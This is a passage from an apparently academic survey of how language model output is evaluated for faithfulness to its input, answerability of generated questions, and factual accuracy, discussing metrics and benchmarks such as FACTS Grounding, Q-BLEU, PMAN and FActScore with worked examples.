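Maynez and colleagues tried this with an entailment model trained on pairs of single sentences, which made it poorly suited to whole articles. Its scores still had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with human judgements of faithfulness. The best correlation for ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences a summary shares with a human-written one, was 0.20. When they used the entailment score to choose among the four systems' summaries, 31.5% of those chosen were faithful, compared with 26.9% for the best single system. However, a system can get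 a high entailment score by copying the article's first sentence, so they recommend combining the score with a measure that uses human-written summaries.

Question-answering checks take a less direct route:

1. One model writes questions that the output answers, and records the answers.
2. Another model answers the same questions using only the input.
3. The score is the proportion of questions on which the answers match.

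For output D, the first model might generate the question "Where did Eiffel's company build it?" with the answer "Lyon". No city is mentioned in the passage, so the check catches the error. But if the question is "Whose company built it in Lyon?", both answers are "Eiffel's", and D passes because the error is in the question rather than in the answers being compared.

One system's summary said that a coal mine had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine", and the question generated from it asked what type of mine had collapsed. "Coal" was correct according to the article, but that did not show whether the rest of the sentence was faithful. The question-answering method's correlation with human judgements was only 0.04. Maynez and colleagues suspected that errors had accumulated across the several models it used, and they expected better question generation to help, so the result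 is stronger evidence against their early version than against the idea.

The third method uses an LLM judge. The evaluator divides the output into claims, gives the judge the input and asks it to label each claim. The evaluator can then report the proportion of supported claims or pass an output only if the input supports all of them. This choice has a large effect on the results for long outputs. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being supported, the average proportion of supported claims is 98% at any length, but an output with 20 claims passes the all-or-nothing test only about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰), and one with 50 claims passes about 36% of the time.

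### Grounding benchmarks

A response is *grounded* when the supplied material supports it. Grounding benchmarks give models the same set of documents and measure how often their responses are grounded. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,719 prompts, half of them private so that developers can't train on them. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a user's request, and an instruction to rely only on the document. The requests include summarizing, answering questions and rewriting, but none requires creativity, mathematics or expert knowledge.

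Three LLM judges each decide whether a response is grounded, and a single unsupported claim fails it. The benchmark's score is the average of the three judges' pass rates, after a separate check fails responses that don't answer the request. Without that check, a model could score well by saying almost nothing. For example, if a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, the answer that it "faced challenges" is grounded but useless, so it fails. The check sets a minimum for recall, which the benchmark doesn't measure directly.

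The judges were far from perfect. Jacovi and colleagues tested seven prompt templates per judge on about 400 responses that people had labelled. Most of these responses were grounded, so a judge could agree with people often by approving nearly everything. With one template, GPT-4o agreed with the human label 85% of the time while passing 94% of the ungrounded responses. The researchers avoided this trap by choosing templates with a measure that gives both classes equal weight, but substantial errors remained:

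| Judge, with its chosen template | Ungrounded responses passed | Grounded responses failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 17% |

We can use these rates to estimate how far the judges would distort a score. If a model grounds 80% of its responses, the Gemini judge would pass 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.56, or about 87%, and the GPT-4o judge about 73%. The average over all three judges is the correct 80%, but only because their errors happen to cancel. For a model that grounds 50% of its responses, the average would be about 67%, so a real difference of 30 points between the two models would look like 13. This assumes the error rates are the same for every model, which is unlikely to be exactly true, but lenient judges will generally overrate weaker models.

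The review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash led the initial leaderboard with 83.6%. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues kept the prompts but changed the judges for the second version, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored highest of 15 models, with 74.2%, while GPT-5 scored 69.6% and OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%. The top score probably fell because the new judges were stricter, since the models had improved in most other ways. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

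Newer models have since replaced all of these, but one comparison suggests that a model can improve at answering factual questions from memory while getting worse at keeping to a document. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on such questions, up from 63.2% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it scored 69.0% on grounding, about five points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The same suite's test of questions about images checks for omissions more directly. People list the essential facts for each question, and a response has to include them and avoid contradictions. GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 64.7% of responses and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 58.8%, but Gemini covered the essential facts more often (67.7% against 59.9%) and had a slightly higher combined score. The test doesn't penalise additions as such. It isn't purely a test of faithfulness, because it compares responses with the list and common knowledge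 as well as the image.

### What counts as the input

So far the input has been a single document, but a modern language model usually receives much more. In one FACTS Grounding prompt, which includes an article about window-cleaning robots, the user mentions a sister who lives in New York with her dog. A response that mentions the sister adds to the article but not to the prompt. Jacovi and colleagues count the whole prompt as the input, so they would accept the mention.

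Instructions are also part of the prompt, but a claim can't contradict an instruction such as "use three bullet points". *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless counts a failure to follow instructions as a faithfulness error, partly because people often don't separate the instruction from the material. Under this definition, faithfulness includes doing what the user wants as well as agreeing with what the input says.

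When the input includes no document, an answer can be judged against it only by whether it does what the prompt asks. Alansari and Luqman (2026), in *HalluScore*, gave 17 models 827 questions in Arabic without any supporting text, and counted an answer as unfaithful if it misinterpreted the question. By that standard, only six of GPT-5's answers (0.73%) were unfaithful, although 25% contained factual errors. On FACTS Grounding, about 30% of the same model's responses failed. The languages and tasks also differ, but much of this gap must come from the definition of faithfulness, because answering the right question is much easier than supporting every statement in a long response from one document.

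When a system searches for material before it answers, the retrieved documents are part of the input, at least in that the model reads them, but they need not be part of the frame of reference. In the search test that Cheng and colleagues describe, the results enter the model's context, but the judge sees only the question, the response and an approved answer. A model that faithfully repeats a misleading search result therefore fails, and one that ignores the results and answers correctly from memory passes. Retrieved documents can also disagree. If one dates an event to 1889 and another to 1899, the two together entail both a claim and its denial, and our definitions no longer work. The obvious remedy is to check each document separately and report which ones support the claim.

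The broadest view of the input includes the model's training data. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, defines extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the training data or reality, and the benchmark HalluLens also defines it by the training data. This has some appeal because it is hard to blame a model for not knowing what it never had a chance to learn. But training data and reality can disagree, and a large collection of text will contain both 1889 and 1899, so it would support and contradict almost any popular mistake. Outside evaluators also usually can't inspect the training data. For their test of answers from memory, Cheng and colleagues accept only questions that Wikipedia can answer, because developers are widely assumed to train on it. The evaluator then consults an encyclopedia, just as she would to check the facts.

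### Rival taxonomies and self-contradiction

Taxonomies of hallucination also differ in what they count as a failure of faithfulness. Xu and colleagues include self-contradiction. They count additions only in tasks that require strict adherence to the input, and omissions only in tasks that require a complete account of it. Cossio defines intrinsic hallucination as contradiction of the input, but also describes it as logical inconsistency within the output and includes the omission of crucial details. Belz and colleagues treat self-contradiction as a fault of the output alone.

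The disagreement over self-contradiction sometimes makes no difference to the score. Suppose an output says that the Eiffel Tower is 300 metres tall and later that it is 330. No consistent input can entail both, so at least one claim lacks support. A test that requires support for every claim, such as FACTS Grounding, should fail every self-contradictory output, however the taxonomy classifies the error. But some tests check only for contradictions of the input, and the absence of contradictions may be enough to meet the criterion that Belz and colleagues call consistency with input. The input passage about the Eiffel Tower doesn't mention height, so both figures are additions, and the output passes unless the evaluator also counts self-contradiction.

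Contradictions of the input are also hard to tell apart from contradictions within the output in practice. Xu and colleagues trained a model to sort errors into their eleven categories, and it often confused the two. It separated outputs with errors from those without 89% of the time, but assigned the exact category only 83% of the time. Combined error rates are probably safer to compare across papers than separate rates for each kind of contradiction.

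### A question judged against earlier questions

Earlier turns in a conversation can belong to any of the three frames. Chai and Wan (2020) built a system that generates a series of questions and had evaluators judge whether each question was coherent with the previous ones. Belz and colleagues classified this as external in 2020. Under the 2025 taxonomy, however, the relevance of a reply to the dialogue history is relative to the input, because the system receives the history. That taxonomy also allows "output" to mean a set of outputs, so coherence between questions could equally count as a quality of the output alone.

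The 2020 classification is inconsistent on this point even within a single study. Chai and Wan also asked whether each question used correct pronouns, and Belz and colleagues classed that as output-only. But an evaluator can't judge the pronoun in Q3, "When did it open?", without the earlier questions.

The choice among the three labels is a matter of convention as long as the evaluators see the same things and answer the same question. If one team shows the earlier questions and another doesn't, Q3 will get different scores under any label. It also matters whether the system had access to the earlier questions. If it didn't, an incoherent series shows that the designers should have supplied them, but we can learn little from it about how well the system uses what it receives.

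## Answerability and the several things it can mean

Some systems write questions for reading tests, for quizzes or to train other systems. A question usually makes few claims that an input could support or contradict, so researchers often check whether the input contains the information needed to answer it. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021), a form for recording how a human evaluation was run, defines *answerability* as how fully a generated question can be answered from the input.

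By this definition, Q1 ("When did the Eiffel Tower open?") is fully answerable from the Eiffel passage, because the passage gives a year. The year is wrong (1899 instead of 1889), but the definition doesn't require a true answer. Q2 ("How tall is the Eiffel Tower?") isn't answerable from the passage, although anyone can look up the height. Q3 ("When did it open?") is answerable, since a reader with the passage knows what "it" is. A teacher who chose quiz questions by answerability alone would keep Q1 and mark the correct date as wrong.

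A small change of wording can make truth relevant again. As an example of answerability, Belz and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Harrison and Walker, in which people rated on a four-point scale how much of the information required to "correctly answer" a question was in the passage. An evaluator who knows the tower's history could reasonably say that the passage has none of the information required for Q1.

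### Five readings

Researchers use "answerable" in at least five ways:

- The input contains an answer (the standard definition).
- The question's own wording is complete, so a reader can tell what it asks without seeing anything else.
- A given target answer fits the question. Many systems receive a passage and an answer, and have to write a question that leads to that answer.
- Someone could answer the question from general knowledge or an encyclopedia.
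- In question answering, the documents that a system receives contain an answer to the question that it also receives.

The table applies the first four readings to our three questions, with "Gustave Eiffel's company" as the target answer.

| Question | From the passage | Complete wording | By the target answer | From general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Q2 | no | yes | no | yes |
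| Q3 | yes | no | no | no |

With "1899" as the target answer, Q1 and Q3 would pass the third test. The second and fourth columns happen to match here, but they can differ. For example, "What did Gustave Eiffel eat for breakfast on the day the tower opened?" is clear, but probably nobody knows the answer.

The fifth reading involves the same comparison as the first, but here the user wrote the question, so the result isn't a judgement of the system's output. The evaluator uses it to decide what a good response would be. A good response would answer Q1 and, for Q2, acknowledge that the passage doesn't give the height.

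### Ratings made without the source

Nema and Khapra (2018) proposed a well-known metric for answerability in *Towards a Better Metric for Evaluating Question Generation Systems*. They objected to scoring generated questions with BLEU, which measures similarity to a human-written target. For the target "Who was the director of Titanic?", "Who was the director of?" scores 81.9 out of 100 and "director of Titanic?" scores 36.8, although only the second gives a reader enough information to answer it.

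To find out which words matter, they took 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia paragraphs), WikiMovies (about a database of films) and VQA (about images). They damaged the questions in one of four ways:

- removing function words, such as "the" and "of"
- removing up to three named entities
- removing other content words
- changing the question word, for example from "who" to "what"

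They damaged the questions artificially because evaluators had found 200 questions from an existing system too poor in quality for a systematic study. Twenty-five computer science graduates then rated the damaged questions from 1 (all the important information is missing) to 5 (all of it is present). Two people rated each question, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.63 to 0.81 depending on the dataset.

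BLEU scores had almost no relation to these ratings. For the usual version, which counts sequences of up to four words, the Pearson correlation was 0.065 on SQuAD, −0.020 on WikiMovies and −0.086 on VQA. None of these differed significantly from zero.

Nema and Khapra's alternative still compares the generated question with a target question, but gives more weight to the words that matter. It sorts words into four kinds: named entities, other content words, question words and function words. For each kind $i$, let $m_i$ be the number of words in the generated question that match the target, $g_i$ the number of words of that kind in the generated question, and $t_i$ the number in the target. With weights $w_i$ that add up to 1,

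$$P = \sum_i w_i \frac{m_i}{g_i}, \qquad R = \sum_i w_i \frac{m_i}{t_i}, \qquad \text{answerability} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The final score mixes this with BLEU:

$$\text{Q-BLEU} = \delta \times \text{answerability} + (1-\delta) \times \text{BLEU}$$

They fitted the weights to 300 of the ratings for each dataset. For SQuAD, with a BLEU that counts only single words, this gave weights of 0.41 for named entities, 0.36 for content words, 0.20 for question words and 0.03 for function words, and a $\delta$ of 0.66.

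Suppose Q1 is the target and a system generates Q3, "When did it open?" The question word and the content word match, as does one of the two function words ("did" but not "it"), but the name is missing. If we count a missing kind as zero, P, R and therefore answerability are all 0.36 + 0.20 + 0.03 × ½ = 0.575. Three of the four words match, which would give a BLEU of 0.75, but the penalty for short outputs lowers it to about 0.45. Q-BLEU is then 0.66 × 0.575 + 0.34 × 0.45, or about 0.53. The ungrammatical "When Eiffel Tower open?" gets about 0.85, which is the kind of result Nema and Khapra wanted.

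However, "In what year was the Eiffel Tower inaugurated?" scores only about 0.41, although it is clear and asks for the same thing as Q1. *Automatic Answerability Evaluation for Question Generation* (Wang, Funakoshi and Okumura, 2023) objects to the metric because many different questions can have the same answer, and a metric based on overlapping words can't recognise most of them.

Q-BLEU tracked the ratings better than BLEU did on questions that Nema and Khapra hadn't used for fitting. Its correlation with them was 0.83 on WikiMovies, 0.41 on VQA and 0.26 on SQuAD. But the ratings probably didn't measure answerability in the standard sense, because the raters never saw the source.

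In early trials, Nema and Khapra showed raters the source and found that the raters used it to fill gaps in the questions. A rater who saw a picture of a cat drinking milk could easily guess what "What is the drinking?" was supposed to ask, and would mark it as answerable. Nema and Khapra regarded this as a bias, so they hid the source and told raters only whether a question was about a document, a database or an image.

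By the standard definition, the raters who saw the cat were right, since they could answer the question from the input. Raters who don't see the input can judge only whether the question is complete, not whether the input answers it. They would presumably give Q2 a 5 however little the passage said about height. Q-BLEU doesn't use the input either, since it compares the question with a target question.

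Even "completeness" may be too generous a description. The raters gave "What person congratulated him?" 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, although they could not know who "him" was. They may have assumed that the document would identify him, or they may have rated only how damaged the question looked.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests how much the source matters. Nema and Khapra trained question-answering models on damaged questions and tested them on intact ones. On WikiMovies, where a model needs a name to look up the answer, removing names from the training questions cut the share of correct answers from 76.5% to 18.0%. On SQuAD, where the model also has the paragraph, removing names lowered F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, only from 76.5 to 73.8. No other kind of damage did less harm, even though the questions without names had the lowest Q-BLEU of the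 four kinds. The paragraph probably made it clear enough who or what most questions were about.

Fu, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *QGEval*, later collected ratings from people who did see the passage. Three raters used a 1-to-3 scale to score 3,000 questions written by 14 systems and by people. Q-BLEU's correlation with their answerability scores was 0.11, not much better than BLEU's 0.08. Most questions got the top score, which leaves little variation for any metric to track, and the highest correlation among the 15 metrics tested was only 0.21.

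### Checks that use the passage

Roemmele, Sidhpura and colleagues (2021), in *AnswerQuest*, took up Nema and Khapra's call to evaluate answerability, but judged it relative to the source text. They gave each generated question and its paragraph to a question-answering system, then compared the system's answer with the intended one. The best of their three generators got an F1 of 0.55. Human-written questions got only 0.72, even though all of them had answers in the text, so much of the shortfall must be due to the answering system. *Exploiting Intrinsic Duality for Multi-Hop Question Generation* (2026) warns of the opposite error, in which a strong answering system gets the right answer despite flaws in the question's wording.

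Roemmele and colleagues also had people judge the questions in two steps. Raters first scored the clarity of the wording from 1 to 4. If they gave a 3 or 4, they then said whether the paragraph contained an answer and, if it did, marked it. A question passed only if someone marked the intended answer. About 40% of the best generator's questions passed, compared with 79% of the human-written ones. This procedure applies three of our readings in order, so a researcher can see at which step a question failed.

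Wang and colleagues' metric, PMAN, tests whether the target answer fits the question. An LLM judge receives the passage, the question and the target answer. It answers the question itself, compares the two answers, and replies YES or NO. With GPT-4 as the judge, the replies matched the researchers' labels for 88 of 100 generated questions (excluding yes/no questions, which they tested separately). The judge was somewhat lenient, approving about a fifth of the questions that the researchers had rejected.

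PMAN also exposed a failure of BLEU. Among four question generators, one built on GPT-4 had the lowest BLEU score but by far the highest share of answerable questions, 97% according to both the judge and the researchers. The researchers' matching figure makes it less of a concern here that GPT-4 was grading its own work. Q1 with the target answer "1899" would be a harder case for PMAN. A judge that answered "1889" from memory would reject the question based on outside knowledge instead of the passage.

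Checking a question against its target answer, as well as the passage, can make a large difference to its rating. In the study by Fu and colleagues, questions from GPT-3.5 (with a few examples in the prompt) scored 2.85 out of 3 for answerability from the passage, slightly above the human-written questions at 2.83. For whether the target answer fitted, GPT-3.5's questions scored 2.34 and the human-written ones 2.77, because GPT-3.5 often wrote a good question that the target answer didn't answer.

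Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem. In *From Model to Classroom* (2025), which evaluated questions in Portuguese, the most common fault was that the text contained an answer but none of the options matched it. Some of the human-written questions had answerability faults too.

*YourBench* (2025) stays closest to the standard definition. It describes a tool that generates test questions for language models from any collection of documents. A question counts as valid only if a reader can answer it from the supplied text alone, it is clear and sensible, and the citations support the answer. Twenty annotators checked about 2,000 questions, with three ratings for each, and about 85% were valid on average. The best generator, o3 mini, reached 96%, though it tended to ask routine questions.

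*YourBench* also automatically checks that quoted citations appear in the document, which catches invented quotations but not irrelevant ones. All its documents date from after 1 March 2025, so the models of the time were unlikely to know their contents already. This helps to separate answers based on the text from answers based on memory.

### When the question is part of the input

SQuAD 2.0, a dataset from 2018, did much to establish the fifth reading. Every question in the original SQuAD had an answer in its paragraph, so a system could always guess a phrase from it. The new version added questions that looked answerable but weren't, and the training set grew from 87,599 questions to 130,319. To do well, a system had to detect when the paragraph had no answer.

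The same issue arises in systems that search for documents and pass them to a language model together with the user's question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the documents sufficient if they support a plausible answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

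An evaluator can apply this definition without knowing the correct answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so with 93% accuracy on 115 deliberately difficult cases. Joren and colleagues explicitly allow the documents to contain a wrong answer, so the Eiffel passage is sufficient for Q1.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) treats such cases in the opposite way. In one condition, the researchers replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible false one, much as our passage has 1899 in place of 1889, and expected the model to decline to answer. But a model can't detect the error from the Eiffel passage alone and needs outside knowledge to do so. A model that answered "1899" would give the answer the passage supports and still fail the test. Both designs are reasonable, but this one tests resistance to false information, not answerability from the input.

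Sufficiency also doesn't determine whether a model will answer correctly. Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases where the documents were insufficient. Sometimes the models had only two or three options to guess from, and sometimes they had already learned the missing fact. A system that declines whenever its documents are insufficient would lose these correct answers.

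Supplying documents made the models less likely to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Much of that drop is welcome, since the documents often contained the answer. However, the models also gave many wrong answers when the documents were insufficient. All these models date from 2024.

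Newer tests of whether models decline unanswerable questions cover many kinds of unanswerability. AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark that *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes, includes six:

- The context lacks something that the question depends on.
- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question has a false premise.
- The question is subjective.
- The question has several possible meanings.
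- The answer has changed since the model's training.

Only the first is clearly about the input. The fifth is largely about wording, and most of the others depend on the world. Yet the benchmark labels every question as either answerable or unanswerable. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) also mixes questions with no definitive answer, questions from SQuAD 2.0, and questions whose supporting document the researchers had removed. An average over all these kinds is hard to interpret, because a model might reliably recognise that nobody knows what Eiffel had for breakfast and still fail to notice that a passage doesn't give the tower's height. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) isolates missing information by deleting one example from each solvable language puzzle, so that the solvable and unsolvable versions are otherwise identical.

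Evaluators also have to decide what counts as declining. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), the unanswerable questions are about web pages newer than the models' training data, so they do have answers, and GPT-OSS 120B scored 19.8% on them even without searching. When models had no search results, 32.4% of their responses to these questions denied the question's premise, compared with 13.8% after one round of search. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) instructs its judge to count both "I don't know" and pointing out a problem with the question as declining. But if a model doesn't know who reopened the Eiffel Tower after recent repairs, saying so is true, while replying that there were no repairs may be false.

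The results depend a lot on the setup. *Load-Bearing Context* summarises earlier studies as consistently finding that models answer confidently without enough evidence. By contrast, *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) told models to output "No answer" if the context was insufficient, and three of them had F1 scores above 0.88 for telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. That result comes from a single dataset with explicit instructions. The two findings are compatible because a model may be able to recognise a gap in its documents and still not mention it unless asked.

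### Degree or error?

Belz and colleagues class answerability as a goodness criterion, which implies that we can't normally say when a question is as answerable as it could be. This is doubtful for Q1, since the passage states the year outright. More generally, a question is as answerable as it can be if the input supports a complete answer and the wording leaves no doubt about what is being asked.

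Partial answerability doesn't rule this out. "Who built the Eiffel Tower, when did it open, and how tall is it?" has three parts, and the passage answers two. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) scores such partly covered questions part by part, so the score is a matter of degree but still counts errors, like the proportion of a summary's claims that the article supports. Clarity of wording is harder to count because a question can be slightly or very vague without containing a definite number of mistakes. So the goodness label fits the second reading better than the first.

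Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) treat question quality in *ErrEval* mainly as a matter of errors. They trained a small model to detect ten kinds, including incomplete questions, vague questions, questions about information the passage doesn't mention, and questions that don't fit the target answer. They then give the detected errors to an LLM judge before it scores the question.

This made judges less lenient, but still too lenient. Without the list of errors, a small Llama 3 judge gave the top score for answerability to 83.7% of the questions that people had scored 2 or lower out of 3. With the list, it still did so for 71.7%. GPT-4o's accuracy at separating answerable from unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 questions rose only from 84.9% to 86.3%.

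The error labels may be more useful to developers than the improved scores, because a score of 2 out of 3 could reflect problems that need different fixes. If a system generates Q2, developers can see from the label "information not mentioned" that the question needs a different passage, whereas Q3 needs only a noun in place of "it".

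## Judging the text against knowledge of the world

A text can be faithful to its input and still be wrong. Output A, for example, repeats the passage's incorrect date of 1899. An evaluator needs knowledge from outside the input to catch this error. Papers usually call this kind of correctness "factual accuracy", but they use the term for two different criteria, and a sentence can meet one and fail the other.

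### Truth and agreement with a source

In their 2025 taxonomy, Belz and colleagues define *factual truth* by how few real-world untruths a system produces, and *relative factual accuracy* by how few untruths it produces according to a given source of information.

The difference matters most when sources conflict. An evaluator of factual truth usually gets a procedure, such as searching the web, and has to decide which pages to believe when they disagree. An evaluator of relative factual accuracy gets one source and treats whatever it states as fact. The source can be a database, a website or a novel, as long as it isn't expected to contradict itself.

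If an encyclopedia misprints the Eiffel Tower's date as 1899, output A is accurate relative to that encyclopedia and output B isn't, even though B is true. Most readers presumably care about truth, but agreement with a source is easier to check, and another team can repeat the check later if someone has kept a copy.

### Marking errors with the open web

The taxonomy's example of factual truth comes from *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020). The researchers studied 21 basketball reports that three systems had generated from tables of game statistics. Three annotators read each report and could use any website to find out what had happened in the game. They marked every error, corrected it and assigned it to a category: wrong number, wrong name, wrong word, misleading context, not checkable, or other. The researchers then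 combined the three sets of marks by majority.

The reports averaged 289 words and contained 418 errors in total, or about 20 each. Wrong numbers (184) and wrong names (105) were the most common. Belz and colleagues give the average as 19 errors per report, perhaps because they left out 21 errors for which no majority of annotators agreed on a category.

Thomson and Reiter considered marking every fact that was missing from the systems' data as an error, but decided not to. One report said the Phoenix Suns' next game was away in Boston, though the data contained nothing about the next game. The system had made this up, but under their protocol it would not be an error if the Suns did play there next. They thought users cared more about whether a statement was true than whether it came from the data. This choice also made annotation easier, because an annotator who knows basketball doesn't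 have to check whether each fact she recognises is also in the data.

By this standard, an automatic metric that compared the reports with the data caught only 34% of the wrong numbers and 39% of the wrong names, although earlier papers had reported scores above 90% on it. For example, it couldn't check a half-time score because the data listed points by quarter.

The protocol is expensive, at about $30 and half an hour of a researcher's time per report. Web access doesn't settle every disagreement. Annotators with the same facts about a basketball game disagreed about whether one team's "frontcourt" had "done most of the damage", because some people think a frontcourt has three players and others think it has two.

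### FActScore

The best-known measure of relative factual accuracy comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They argue that a statement's truthfulness should depend on a source that users trust, because different sources often conflict. The automatic version has four steps:

1. Split the text into claims.
2. Retrieve passages from the source that might bear on each claim.
3. Label each claim as supported or not supported.
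4. Calculate the proportion of supported claims.

For a response $y$ with a set of claims $A_y$, and a source $C$,

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 otherwise. A system's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over all the prompts it answers, leaving out any it declines.

Splitting sentences into claims matters because a sentence can be partly right. In ChatGPT's biographies, 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. The formula assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims are equally important, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues tested the method on biographies, with Wikipedia as the source, because these fit the assumptions fairly well.

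Human annotators first did the splitting and labelling, for biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. These systems are obsolete, but their scores show how much a scoring rule can matter. Annotators marked some claims as irrelevant to the person, and the published percentages imply that these claims stayed in the denominator. Without them, PerplexityAI's score rises to about 85% and ChatGPT's to about 65%. Much of PerplexityAI's apparent inaccuracy was therefore off-topic material, which it often copied from search results.

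The automatic version retrieves five passages from the person's own Wikipedia page and asks a language model whether the claim is true or false. For each of the three systems, at least one variant came within two percentage points of the human score, but this compares only averages, in which opposite mistakes cancel. As the checker, ChatGPT labeled individual claims more accurately than a smaller model did, but most of its mistakes were approving unsupported claims, so it tended to overestimate the overall score.

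### One biography, several scores

Suppose a system writes a biography of Henri Duval, an engineer invented for this example, and we split it into ten claims. The table shows which claims each source supports.

| Claim | Duval's encyclopedia article | Whole encyclopedia | Open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| He was French. | yes | yes | yes |
| He was born in Dijon. | yes | yes | yes |
| He was born in 1851. | yes | yes | no |
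| He studied in Paris. | yes | yes | yes |
| He joined Eiffel's company in 1880. | yes | yes | yes |
| He worked on the Eiffel Tower. | yes | yes | yes |
| The tower opened in 1889. | no | yes | yes |
| He published a memoir. | no | no | yes |
| He married twice. | no | no | yes |
| He died in Lyon. | no | no | no |
| **Score** | **0.6** | **0.7** | **0.8** |

The article about Duval doesn't mention when the tower opened, but the article about the tower does. The memoir is listed in an online library catalogue, and the second marriage appears in an old newspaper that is also online. An evaluator can discover from a scan of the birth register that the encyclopedia has the wrong year of birth. Duval died in Paris, according to every source.

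The text is the same in all three columns. The first two scores measure factual accuracy relative to different sources, and the third is an attempt to measure factual truth. The score changes by only 0.2 between the first column and the last, but four of the ten labels change, three from "no" to "yes" and one from "yes" to "no".

### Checking with a search engine

In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, which checks claims against Google search results instead of Wikipedia. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes its steps. A language model splits the response into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "the film" with the film's title. The model then checks that the claim is relevant, writes a search query and reads the results, repeating the search five times by default. Finally,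 it decides whether the results support the claim. In the paper's test, SAFE took nearly 29 minutes and cost 49 cents per response, whereas FActScore took 40 seconds and cost 2 cents.

Zhao and colleagues also built a cheaper method, BAFE, which checks each claim against a Wikipedia page and runs a single Google search only if the page doesn't support it. To compare all three methods, they had three people with full internet access label each of 786 claims from biographies. FActScore matched the majority label on 70% of claims, SAFE on 84% and BAFE on 89%.

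These figures measure how closely each method matches what people conclude from the open web. They don't show that FActScore is bad at checking claims against a given article, since some of its disagreements with the raters must be over claims that are true but missing from the page. In the Duval example, even if FActScore perfectly identified which claims his article supports, it would agree with the open-web labels on only six claims out of ten.

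The percentages also aren't corrected for chance agreement, which would be high for a model like GPT-4o. When Zhao and colleagues later used BAFE to evaluate biographies written by GPT-4o, they found support for more than 90% of the claims.

BAFE has a further bias because it never rechecks a claim that Wikipedia supports. Its search can correct the verdict on a true claim that Wikipedia omits, but not on a false claim that Wikipedia contains. BAFE would therefore accept both Duval's memoir and his incorrect year of birth, and give the biography a score of 0.9, higher than any in the table.

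### What an incomplete source can establish

Min and colleagues tested how often gaps in Wikipedia caused true claims to be judged unsupported. They searched the whole web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about little-known people and found support for three, including the title of a memoir by the campaigner Hibo Wardere. With such a small sample, the real proportion could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%.

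One of their main findings holds even at the top of that range. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most widely mentioned people to 16% for the rarest. If 27% of the remaining claims about the rarest people were true, the corrected score would still be only about 39%.

Much of the 30% disagreement that Zhao and colleagues found may come from checking only one Wikipedia page. The figure seems to suggest much bigger gaps, and they attribute it mainly to limited coverage. But in their example, the missing fact was who directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The page for the film names the director, although the page for Lanny Flaherty, the subject of the biography, doesn't.

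If a source is incomplete but otherwise correct, we can still put limits on how much of a text is true. Let $S$ be the proportion of claims that the source supports, $D$ the proportion that it contradicts, and $T$ the proportion that are true. Then

$$S \le T \le 1 - D$$

Duval's article supports six of the biography's ten claims, contradicts one (his place of death) and omits three, so between 60% and 90% of them should be true. FActScore gives only the lower limit, because it uses the same label for contradicted and missing claims. A score of 0.6 therefore isn't evidence that the other 40% of the claims are false. The lower limit can also be wrong if the source is wrong, as Duval's year of birth shows.

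Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims and found that Wikipedia directly contradicted only 13. Seven were missing from pages that would probably have mentioned them if they were true, five were subjective, three were annotation errors, one was irrelevant, and one came from a mistake in Wikipedia.

Comparing systems requires an extra assumption that the source covers each system's chosen topics equally well. If one system writes mostly about Duval's career and another mostly about his family, and his article says less about his family, the second system will get a lower score even if everything it says is true.

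### External source or input?

Researchers disagree about which frame of reference FActScore uses. Belz and colleagues treat its knowledge source as external. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, describe FActScore as a method for detecting intrinsic hallucinations, which they define as contradictions of the prompt. They argue that the knowledge source should be treated as a document that the text has to abide by.

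The external reading fits the original experiment better. The prompt only asked for a biography of a named person. ChatGPT and InstructGPT had no search tool and never received the Wikipedia article. FActScore also penalises claims that the article doesn't mention. Such claims add to the article rather than contradict it, so "intrinsic" would be the wrong word even if the article counted as input.

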